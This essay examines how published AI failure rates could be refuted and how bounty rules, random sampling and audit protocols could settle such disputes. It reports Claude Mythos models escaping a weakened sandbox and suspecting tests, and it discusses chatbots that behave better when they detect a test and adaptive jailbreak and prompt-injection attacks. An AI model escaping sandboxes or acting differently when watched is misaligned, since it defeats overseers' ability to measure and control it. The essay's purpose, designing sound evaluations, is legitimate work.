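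Khilji and colleagues also used the fresh votes to rule out an unlucky sample as the explanation. They calculated a lower bound on the radius the formula would give with the exact vote shares. All 12 changes were smaller than that bound, at 86% to 99% of it, so the formula would still have given false certificates with infinitely many votes.

The result covers one network at one noise level, so 12 out of 128 doesn't estimate how often such certificates fail elsewhere. It also doesn't apply to the separate certificate for graphs. For images, counting the discarded votes in the total fixes the error. With the original formula, 44.1% of the full set of 2,021 photographs, from which the 128 came, had a correct answer and a reported radius above 0.5. The figure was 17.5% with the corrected calculation and 24.0% with ordinary smoothing, which discards no votes.

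## What would refute a failure rate published for a language model?

A failure rate published for a language model usually describes how often one version of the model failed on one set of test prompts. To refute it, a challenger has to either show that the developer miscounted the failures or repeat the test with the same version, settings and set of prompts and get a clearly different rate. Even a serious failure on a prompt outside that set doesn't contradict the figure.

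### Three published figures

Developers publish these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a rate for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The security firm Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its IPI Arena and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure measures how well Astra resists these attacks. It doesn't estimate how often attackers hijack Astra in ordinary use, which also depends on how many web pages contain an attack.

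Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model gave a harmless answer to requests that break Anthropic's rules, across 16 policy areas and in seven languages. Without a system prompt (instructions a product gives the model before the user's first message), 94.67% (±0.73 points) of answers were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own website, 99.53% (±0.08 points) were. Anthropic deliberately graded the answers strictly, and many of those it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

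The results table gives margins of error instead of the number of answers. If these are ordinary 95% margins for independent answers, they correspond to about 3,600 answers without the system prompt and 28,000 with it.

The third figure comes from tests of whether a model breaks out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. This rate supports a claim about how often the model escapes when a test gives it a strong incentive to, which is very different from how often it escapes during ordinary work.

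Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, except for Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test, the 3.1% could be counted correctly and still be a poor guide to real use.

### A test that could refute one

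The 99.53% figure for Fable 5.1 implies a failure rate of 0.47%, or 0.55% at the top of the margin of error. A challenger who had Anthropic's requests and grading rules could test this by submitting 2,000 of the requests, chosen at random, to the same version of the model with the same system prompt. If the true rate were 0.55%, the challenger would expect 11 harmful answers, and the chance of 20 or more would be just under 1%. Twenty or more harmful answers would therefore refute the figure at an error level of 1%.

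If the challenger wrote the 2,000 requests instead, 20 harmful answers wouldn't refute the published rate, because those requests might be harder or easier than Anthropic's. OpenAI warns that the error rates on several of its own tests don't represent average traffic, because it built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

Some figures are too imprecise to refute easily. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded appropriately 60% of the time, with a margin of 14 points. A measurement of 50% would not contradict that figure.

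Outsiders may also be unable to test the same system as the developer. Anthropic measured its harmless-answer rates without the extra safeguards on its live product, and OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone. A challenger who uses the public product therefore tests the model and the safeguards together. A low failure rate in that test wouldn't confirm the published figure, but a rate clearly above it on the same requests would be strong evidence against it, provided that the safeguards only remove harmful answers.

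### What one published jailbreak refutes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help it was trained to refuse. One published jailbreak doesn't refute any of the three figures, because each already allows for failures. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to more than 5% of its test requests when it had no system prompt, even without clever attacks.

One jailbreak would refute the claim that no jailbreak exists, if the judge accepts the output as a real failure. Anthropic's public statements are more careful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most forbidden requests. The card for Fable 5.1 states that Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak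 of critical severity. Both statements describe the result of a search up to a certain date, so finding such a jailbreak a day later would have made them much less reassuring but not false.

Failed attacks don't establish a failure rate. 10a Labs, an outside company, tried more than 6,700 prompts on Fable 5.1 and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. If those prompts had been drawn at random from a stated distribution, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 2,200. But the testers chose them to try to break the model, and nobody knows how the next attacker's prompts will compare.

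Even a real jailbreak may have produced output from a different model. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher published examples of an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A challenger can get an answer from the wrong model by triggering Fable 5's safety classifiers, which pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The product tells users when this happens, so a challenger should keep that notice with the output.

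### Success after many attempts

As with random trials, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts, each of which succeeds with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a 63% chance in 100 and a 99.3% chance in 500. The failure rate for a single attempt can therefore make a model seem much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

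We can check the formula against published results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a VentureBeat report on Opus 4.6 give figures for two older models over more attempts. The tests were not all the same, so the rows are weak evidence of which model is safer.

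| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | more than 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.15% for Opus 5 would give 2.2% after 15 attempts.

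This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always succeeds in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never succeeds in the other 95. Its success rate is 5% after one attempt per scenario and still 5% after 100, but the formula gives 99.4% for 100 attempts. Whenever scenarios differ and the attempts at each one are independent, the formula overstates the average success rate, because later attempts are wasted on scenarios where the attack has already succeeded.

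For the same reason, nobody can confidently extend a published curve to more attempts. The two figures for Opus 5 would fit a model that fails about 6% of the time on 3.3% of the scenarios and never on the rest. After 100 attempts per scenario, that model would have failed at least once on 3.3% of them. If it instead failed 0.2% of the time on every scenario, the figure would be 18%. Refuting a claim about 100 attempts therefore requires making 100 attempts on each of many scenarios.

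An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the chance doubles after every failure. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then 28%, compared with 4.9% under the formula. OpenAI's card includes a test with attackers that change their strategy in response to the model's answers. When an attacker is allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n.

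The type of attacker and the setting can matter more than the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, and safeguards reduced this to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in one coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. None of these figures refutes another, because each applies to a different distribution of attacks.

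Requiring a model to succeed repeatedly lowers scores on ordinary questions too. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each try. If a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly five times in a row, or answers five close variants correctly, the model's score falls to 86%. This doesn't refute the 97%, which is the share of individual answers that are correct. The lower figure is usually more informative for a user who depends on the model daily.

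### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the failures that such a small test would miss. They call the probability that a prompt gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. If a user sends n prompts with different elicitation probabilities pᵢ, and gets one answer to each, the probability of at least one failure is

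1 − Π (1 − pᵢ), multiplied over i from 1 to n.

This replaces the formula with a single p, and its value often depends mostly on a few very dangerous prompts. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their rule, which they take from the statistics of extreme values, is that for large n

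−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−β),

where they estimate C and β from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The rule predicts that it will shrink by another quarter each time the sample becomes ten times larger, to 2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 (a probability of about 0.6%) and 1.69 for one in 100,000 (about 2%). So even if no prompt in the test fails more than about once in a thousand tries, the rule can still predict that one prompt in 100,000 will fail about once in 50.

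Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests for two Claude models and their base models.

In most of these experiments, they picked a specific harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the model's word probabilities instead of sampling answers. This takes a single pass through the model. It could be very useful to a challenger, because the probability of one harmful answer is a lower limit on the total probability of harmful answers to the prompt, so a high value can help refute a claim. But a low value can't support a claim, because the model could express the same information in other words.

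The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of at least 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of just the worst ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

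A forecast like this can't refute a published rate at a stated error level because it has no confidence level. It also assumes that the pattern in the ten worst prompts continues far beyond the sample, that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt. A worrying forecast is a good reason to draw more prompts, which could then refute the rate.

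### What a certificate covers

A statistical certificate for a language model gives a failure rate over a stated distribution of prompts, with a confidence level. The request-writing model in the experiments by Jones and colleagues defines one such distribution, because anyone with the same model, instructions and settings can draw new requests from it. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 requests about one chemical from this source and gets no harmful answers. The developer can then certify, with 95% confidence, that the tested model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such requests. A challenger could refute this with a few failures in a fresh sample from the same source. The certificate wouldn't cover requests about another chemical or those written by people.

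Recent guarantees cover very different sets of prompts. Emde and colleagues' certificate covers every possible prompt, so a failure on an attacker's prompt counts against it. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers only further coding-agent sessions like the recorded ones. A model could pass Zhou and colleagues' audit and still fail completely on a group too small for the audit to cover.

Even a perfect result is hard to interpret without a distribution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents will meet, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds would be 2.3%. A later successful attack would be consistent with this result, but it would contradict the headline's suggestion that the problem may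 be solved, if "solved" means that no attack works.

### When the model changes

Refuting a failure rate takes time, and developers replace their models quickly. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5, released in June 2026, escaped in 39% of scenarios. The rate fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1 in September and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in November. If a challenger had proved over the autumn that the true rate for Mythos 5.1 was 30%, that would have refuted the published 21% but not the 3.1%, which is for a different model and would need its own test. The old result might still make people doubt Anthropic's counting method, which is a reason to repeat the work on the new model.

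Two published figures for the same named model can also disagree. In the July comparison that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. OpenAI's September card gives the figure as 27.0%, also on a Gray Swan benchmark. Different attacks, different settings or an update to the model could explain the gap. OpenAI says its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models, and Anthropic attributes changes in its older scores to routine test updates.

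Outside testers who evaluate a model before its release can end up testing a different version from the one the public gets. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that the evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's results are therefore evidence about a closely related model rather than the public one.

A model's settings can matter as much as its version. For Fable 5.1, adding the website's system prompt cut the rate of harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of 11. A developer who uses the model with a different system prompt can't rely on either number.

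Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can make a rare failure happen every time or not at all. Suppose a prompt gets a dangerous answer 1% of the time at the normal temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so it will normally give the same answer each time. That answer will probably be a refusal, and a challenger could submit the prompt a thousand times without seeing the failure. If it is the dangerous answer, the failure rate on that prompt is 100%, but this doesn't refute a claim of 1% at the normal temperature. To test that claim, the challenger would have to run the prompt many times at the normal temperature and count the failures.

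## What rules would let a bounty settle such a dispute?

A bounty can settle a dispute about a failure rate if both sides agree in advance on the system, the input distribution, the definition of failure and the statistical test, and if neither side can choose or predict the test inputs. Most AI bounties pay for failures that challengers find by searching. Such failures can refute a claim that a system never fails, but they rarely refute a claim about how often it fails.

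### What existing contests accept as a win

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, held a contest in early 2022 for ways to train AI systems to answer honestly when they know something that people can't check. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant proposed a training method and ARC looked for a counterexample, meaning a possible situation in which the method would produce a dishonest system. The entrant won at least $5,000 if none of the known counterexamples worked and ARC needed a new one. ARC awarded prizes at its own discretion and warned that the rules weren't "fully precise". It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

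One entrant asked whether a counterexample would still rule out a proposal if it was exponentially unlikely. The entrant was imagining a theorem that models of a certain kind almost never learn some unwanted behaviour, so that people could train them until the end of the universe without seeing it once. The answer was that a method may flip coins and fail with small probability, as long as that probability is small in every possible world. This standard accepts probabilistic claims that hold for each input, where the inputs are possible worlds. The entrant's theorem would meet the standard if the chance came from the training method's own randomness, but a method that always failed in one very improbable world would not.

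*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest to test the universal claim that a program never mislabels an unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle. Defenders submit a program that labels each picture as one or the other, or abstains. Attackers get the program's code and weights, and win if they find one unambiguous picture that it labels wrongly. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules require correct labels on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money, although surviving that long wouldn't prove that no such picture exists.

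Developers' jailbreak bounties usually require more than one failure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in a public challenge that followed in February 2025, with over 300,000 chats, and that four teams earned $55,000 in total.

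OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 for getting them with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a prompt that got answers to five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

The number of questions can greatly affect how often a prompt succeeds. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, it will get answers to all of them in 33% of attempts with five questions but only 11% with ten.

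None of these wins would refute a published failure rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its safeguards cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The four teams' wins don't contradict the 4.4% figure, because the teams designed their own attacks.

Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that one OpenAI bounty requires an attack that hijacks an AI agent to work at least half the time. Such a rule needs to state the number of attempts, because an attack that really works 40% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least twice in four attempts, but less than a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100. The rate measures how reliable one attack is, not how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

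### A protocol for a rate claim

Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot fails on at most one request in a million. Before anyone runs a test, the developer commits to:

- the exact system, including the model's weights, system prompt, temperature and safeguards;
- the sampler, a program that turns a random seed into a list of test requests;
- the definition of failure, with instructions for the judge and a procedure for appeals;
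- the bound of one in a million;
- the error level and the test, for example an error level of 1% and a rule that two or more failures in 148,000 random requests refute the claim.

The developer can keep the weights secret by publishing only their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But a hash doesn't prove that the developer's servers are running that file, so the judge, or someone else both sides trust, has to run the file that matches the hash.

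A public source of randomness must supply the seed only after the commitment, because a developer who already knew the seed could train the chatbot to handle those 148,000 requests, much as Voráček and Hein faked certificates on a known test set. The challenger can't choose the seed either, because a challenger with access to the system could try seeds in private and would need only about 100, on average, to find one that "refutes" a true claim.

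*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to sample a private dataset so that others can verify the selection was random. The owner publishes a hash of every item and registers the list with several independent servers. The sample is determined by a randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. The registration names the beacon's current round, and the number published two rounds later determines which items the owner must reveal. Servers reject a registration that arrives too late. The selection is unbiased if at least one of the required servers is honest and too few of the beacon's computers collude to control it.

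The owner can still cheat by registering several times. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the beacon selects 100. The sample has a 35% chance of containing no bad items. If the owner secretly registers five times, the chance that at least one sample contains none is 88%, and the owner can show the auditor only that one. Karamuk and colleagues therefore allow one registration under each agreed name, and the auditor asks the servers directly what they received. Without these rules, the owner could also abandon an unlucky draw and blame a network fault.

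The chatbot test needs the same protection. The developer registers once, and the log must contain an output for every request the seed selects. The rules must also specify in advance what happens if a run crashes, because two failures are enough to decide the result.

If fewer than two requests fail, the challenger has not refuted the claim, but the developer would need a much longer test to support it. The two sides could also agree to use betting scores, which would let them stop the test at any time.

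### How election audits do it

Election officials already use a protocol like this, called a risk-limiting audit. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 10%, a wrong outcome has at least a 90% chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects it.

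The simplest version draws ballots at random and keeps a running score, T, which starts at 1. Suppose the reported winner got 60% of the vote. The auditors subtract a small allowance, say one percentage point, and use 59%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18, and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82. If the election was really a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so T is a betting score against the possibility that the reported winner didn't win.

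The audit confirms the outcome when T goes above 9.9. If T falls below 0.011, the officials count every ballot by hand. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would confirm the result, since 1.18¹⁴ is about 10.1. On average, the audit needs 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the electorate. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's win in California in 2008.

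A comparison audit usually needs fewer ballots, because it compares the machine's reading of each selected ballot with the paper. In an election with 10,000 ballots, a margin of 500 votes and a risk limit of 10%, the auditors can stop after 96 ballots if every one matches. If they find a ballot for a loser that the machine counted for the winner, they need 140 more.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets a timetable for this. Each step has an equivalent in a test of a failure rate.

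| Colorado's audit | Test of a failure rate |
|---|---|
| At least 32 days before the election, the state publishes the risk limit | The claimant publishes the bound and the error level |
| Ten days after the election, counties upload their hashed records of the ballots and of how the machines read them | The claimant publishes hashes of the system and the sampler |
| On day 13, members of the public roll ten-sided dice to make a seed of at least 20 digits | A beacon or a public dice roll supplies the seed |
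| A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots | The sampler turns the seed into a list of requests |
| A board nominated by the main parties reads the ballots, using a published guide to voters' intent | The judge applies the published definition of failure |
| The audit continues until it meets the risk limit or the counties count every ballot | The test continues until the agreed rule decides or the agreed number of draws runs out |

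Anyone who knows the seed can check that the officials audited the right ballots. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) explains that an adversary who knew the seed before officials fixed the order of the ballots could arrange for the selected ballots to support a dishonest outcome. *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for audits that the public can observe, adds that officials should select the seed only once. In May 2026, twenty people in Georgia each rolled one digit of the seed (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026).

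In an election audit, officials bear the burden of confirming the reported result with evidence, so the audit is more like the developer's test for supporting a low failure rate than the challenger's test for refuting one. If the audit evidence falls short, officials can count every ballot. Nobody can try every request to a chatbot, so a claim about its failure rate remains unsupported if the evidence falls short.

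The audit's guarantee depends on an accurate list of where the ballots are and how many are in each batch. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), batch-size errors about as large as the margin of victory can invalidate the risk limit of the most efficient methods. Officials therefore need a separate check that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that without this check, the audit might be "mere theater". Similarly, a chatbot test is of little use if the sampler omits a kind of request that real users send.

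The Colorado Secretary of State reports that the state has audited every election this way since 2017 and has never found a discrepancy caused by a fault in the voting system. This shows that ordinary officials can carry out such a protocol year after year. It is weaker evidence of how well the protocol would work in a dispute where one side had a strong reason to cheat.

### Two hundred challengers

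A bounty invites many people to run the same test. If the claim is true but each test has a 1% chance of rejecting it, the chance that at least one of 200 independent challengers "refutes" it is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The winner would announce the result, and the other 199 would probably say nothing.

The organiser can prevent this by registering every challenger before the draws and dividing the error level among them. For an overall level of 1%, each of the 200 tests gets a level of one in 20,000, so a challenger needs four failures in 148,000 draws instead of two. This barely reduces an honest challenger's chance of success when the claim is badly false. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a test still has a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least four.

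If the organiser doesn't know how many people will enter, they can give the first challenger half of the total error level, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. Voráček uses the same shares for repeated votes. But each later challenger needs more failures than the one before, so it may be better to put all the draws into one public log and apply a single test to it. Challengers could then share the prize in proportion to the draws they paid for.

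The rules could also require a second test on a new seed to confirm any win. A true claim would fail both tests about once in 10,000 attempts, so the chance of a false refutation among 200 challengers would be about 2%.

### Errors by the judge

The judge can easily make more mistakes than the chatbot. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a million trials produce about 100 false alarms, while the claim allows only one real failure. In a test with 148,000 trials, the false alarms would refute the claim more than 99.99% of the time, even if the chatbot were perfectly safe.

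A second review of each flagged answer helps only if it is very accurate. If reviewers wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100, the combined rate of false failures is one in a million trials, which equals the entire bound. If they wrongly confirm one in 1,000, the rate is one in ten million. The test's error level then rises from just under 1% to about 1.2%, which a slightly shorter test would correct.

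An error rate that low is hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the whole judging process produces fewer than one false failure in ten million would require judging 30 million safe answers without a single false failure. It is more practical to publish every answer that counts towards a refutation and let the developer appeal, because a true claim should produce very few such answers.

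Brown and colleagues accept a winning picture only if at least three people agree on what it shows, and the defender can appeal to a review board. If three judges each wrongly flag one safe answer in 100, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly flag only one safe answer in a million. In practice, judges tend to find the same answers confusing, so their errors are not independent.

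Requiring unanimity also makes a panel of judges miss more real failures. If each of three judges independently recognises 90% of failures, all three recognise only 73%. Unanimity therefore makes a refutation harder to achieve but more reliable. In a test meant to support the claim, the same rule would be dangerous because more than a quarter of the failures would go uncounted. The rules could therefore treat a disputed answer as safe when the challenger is trying to refute the claim, and as a failure when the developer is trying to support it.

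### Systems that recognise a test

A commitment to the exact system doesn't help if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a chatbot fails on one request in 10,000 in ordinary use. If it detects 90% of test requests and never fails on those, its failure rate during the test is one in 100,000. The test with 148,000 draws would then reject the claim only 44% of the time, instead of more than 99.99%.

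The tester can make tests harder to recognise by sending requests from ordinary accounts, mixed with real traffic. A stronger defence is to select from conversations that have already happened. Each day, the developer could publish hashes of all the chatbot's conversations, and a beacon could then pick the ones the judge reads. The chatbot would have answered before anyone knew which conversations the judge would read, so it couldn't behave better only in those.

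This also avoids arguments about whether the sampler resembles real use. But the judge would have to read private conversations, and the developer might leave some off the list. Karamuk and colleagues stress that their method guarantees a fair sample only of the items the owner committed to. An outsider could check for omissions by holding some conversations with the chatbot, keeping copies, and asking the developer to show that those conversations are on the list.

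### What should a random draw cost?

A claimed failure rate implies a price. Suppose the developer offers $1 million for a failure on a random draw. If the chatbot fails at most once in a million requests, the prize costs the developer at most $1 per draw on average:

0.000001 × $1,000,000 = $1.

The developer could therefore sell draws at $1 each, plus the cost of running and judging them, and expect not to lose money. A challenger who believes the true rate is one in 10,000 would expect to win $100 for every dollar spent. This is the betting test with real money, and it rewards people who have good reason to doubt the claim.

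A developer's refusal to sell at this price would be some evidence that it doesn't believe the claim, but an honest developer could have several reasons to refuse. Even if the claim is true, selling a million draws carries up to an 8% chance of three or more failures, which would lose the developer at least $2 million. If the claim is false and the rate is one in 10,000, the same sale would lose about $100 million. A judge who wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would add $100 to the average cost of every draw, however safe the chatbot was. The sale might also count as gambling under local law.

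Suppose 60% of developers with true claims would refuse, and 90% of those with false claims. A refusal would then multiply the odds that the claim is false by only 1.5. It would be more informative if the organiser had already dealt with the honest reasons for refusing. For example, a prize of $10,000 at one cent per draw keeps the same odds with a hundredth of the financial risk, and reviewing flagged answers reduces the cost of false alarms. A developer who still refused would have fewer honest explanations. A refusal would not refute the claim in either case, because only failures or a proof can do that.

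Agreeing to sell is weak evidence too, unless the developer sells enough draws. If the limit is 1,000 draws, a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 requests would have a 90% chance of never triggering the prize. A lack of buyers is also hard to interpret, since people may not trust the developer to pay. The organiser can reduce that doubt by collecting the prize money before sales begin. Brown and colleagues similarly let defenders fund the prize for breaking their own program and get the money back if nobody breaks it.

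### Three separate prizes

A bounty with one prize for "breaking" a guarantee encourages people to confuse finding a failing input with refuting the claimed rate. Offering three separate prizes would distinguish the two.

| Prize | What the challenger has to show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Failing input | One input on which the committed system fails | A claim that the system never fails is false, but the rate claim may be true |
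| Refuted rate | Too many failures in the agreed random test, or a set of failing inputs whose combined probability exceeds the bound | The rate claim is false, at the agreed error level if the evidence comes from a sample |
| Broken assumption | Proof that something the guarantee relies on is false | The guarantee loses its support, but the failure rate may still be below the bound |

The prize for refuting a claimed rate has to cover the cost of the test. If it costs 10 cents to run and judge one request, a test of 148,000 sampled requests costs $14,800. A challenger who thinks there is a 50% chance that the claim is badly false needs a prize of about $30,000 to break even on average.

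The prize can also be too large. A test with a 1% error level rejects a true claim up to 1% of the time, so with a prize above about $1.5 million, challengers could profit from these errors by testing claims they believed to be true. A lower error level would allow a larger prize.

The prize for a broken assumption is the hardest to define. Clear cases include a sampler that never produces requests in a language that many users speak, a random number generator that repeats its output, or a live product that differs from the committed system. A panel will have to decide other cases, with some of the discretion that ARC kept for itself. The organiser can limit that discretion by listing the assumptions beforehand and requiring a demonstration that anyone can repeat. Once someone shows that an assumption is broken, the claimant has to correct it and test the claim again.

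### Paying for failures that refute nothing

A challenger may find a dangerous failure that is far too rare to affect the claimed rate. Paying for it gives the developer a chance to fix the fault before attackers use it. This also protects the rate claim, because a rare prompt can become common once it is published. One of the aims of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to create one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

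*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Somebody who can earn $25,000 from a clever prompt has little reason to spend weeks on the much duller work of testing ordinary requests at random. A bounty that pays only for failing inputs could therefore produce hundreds of reports without testing the failure rate.

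The number of failing inputs may also be practically unlimited. If one 20-letter ending breaks a chatbot, thousands of others may break it for the same reason, and a developer who paid for each would pay repeatedly for a single fault. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI's safety bounty already excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that a search engine can easily find.

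The public may also mistake a large payout for proof that the claimed rate was false, or the absence of payouts for proof that it was true. Secrecy makes this worse. OpenAI requires participants in its biology bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is reasonable for dangerous information but makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the meaning of a win or a long period without one.

These are good reasons to limit the payments but not to abolish them, since a failure can do serious harm without refuting the bound. The developer could pay once for each underlying fault, based on how much harm it could cause, and publish the number of awards even when the prompts have to stay secret. A challenger who thinks the fault is common enough to break the bound can describe the class of requests that trigger it, use the beacon to draw a random sample from that class, and compete for the larger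 prize.
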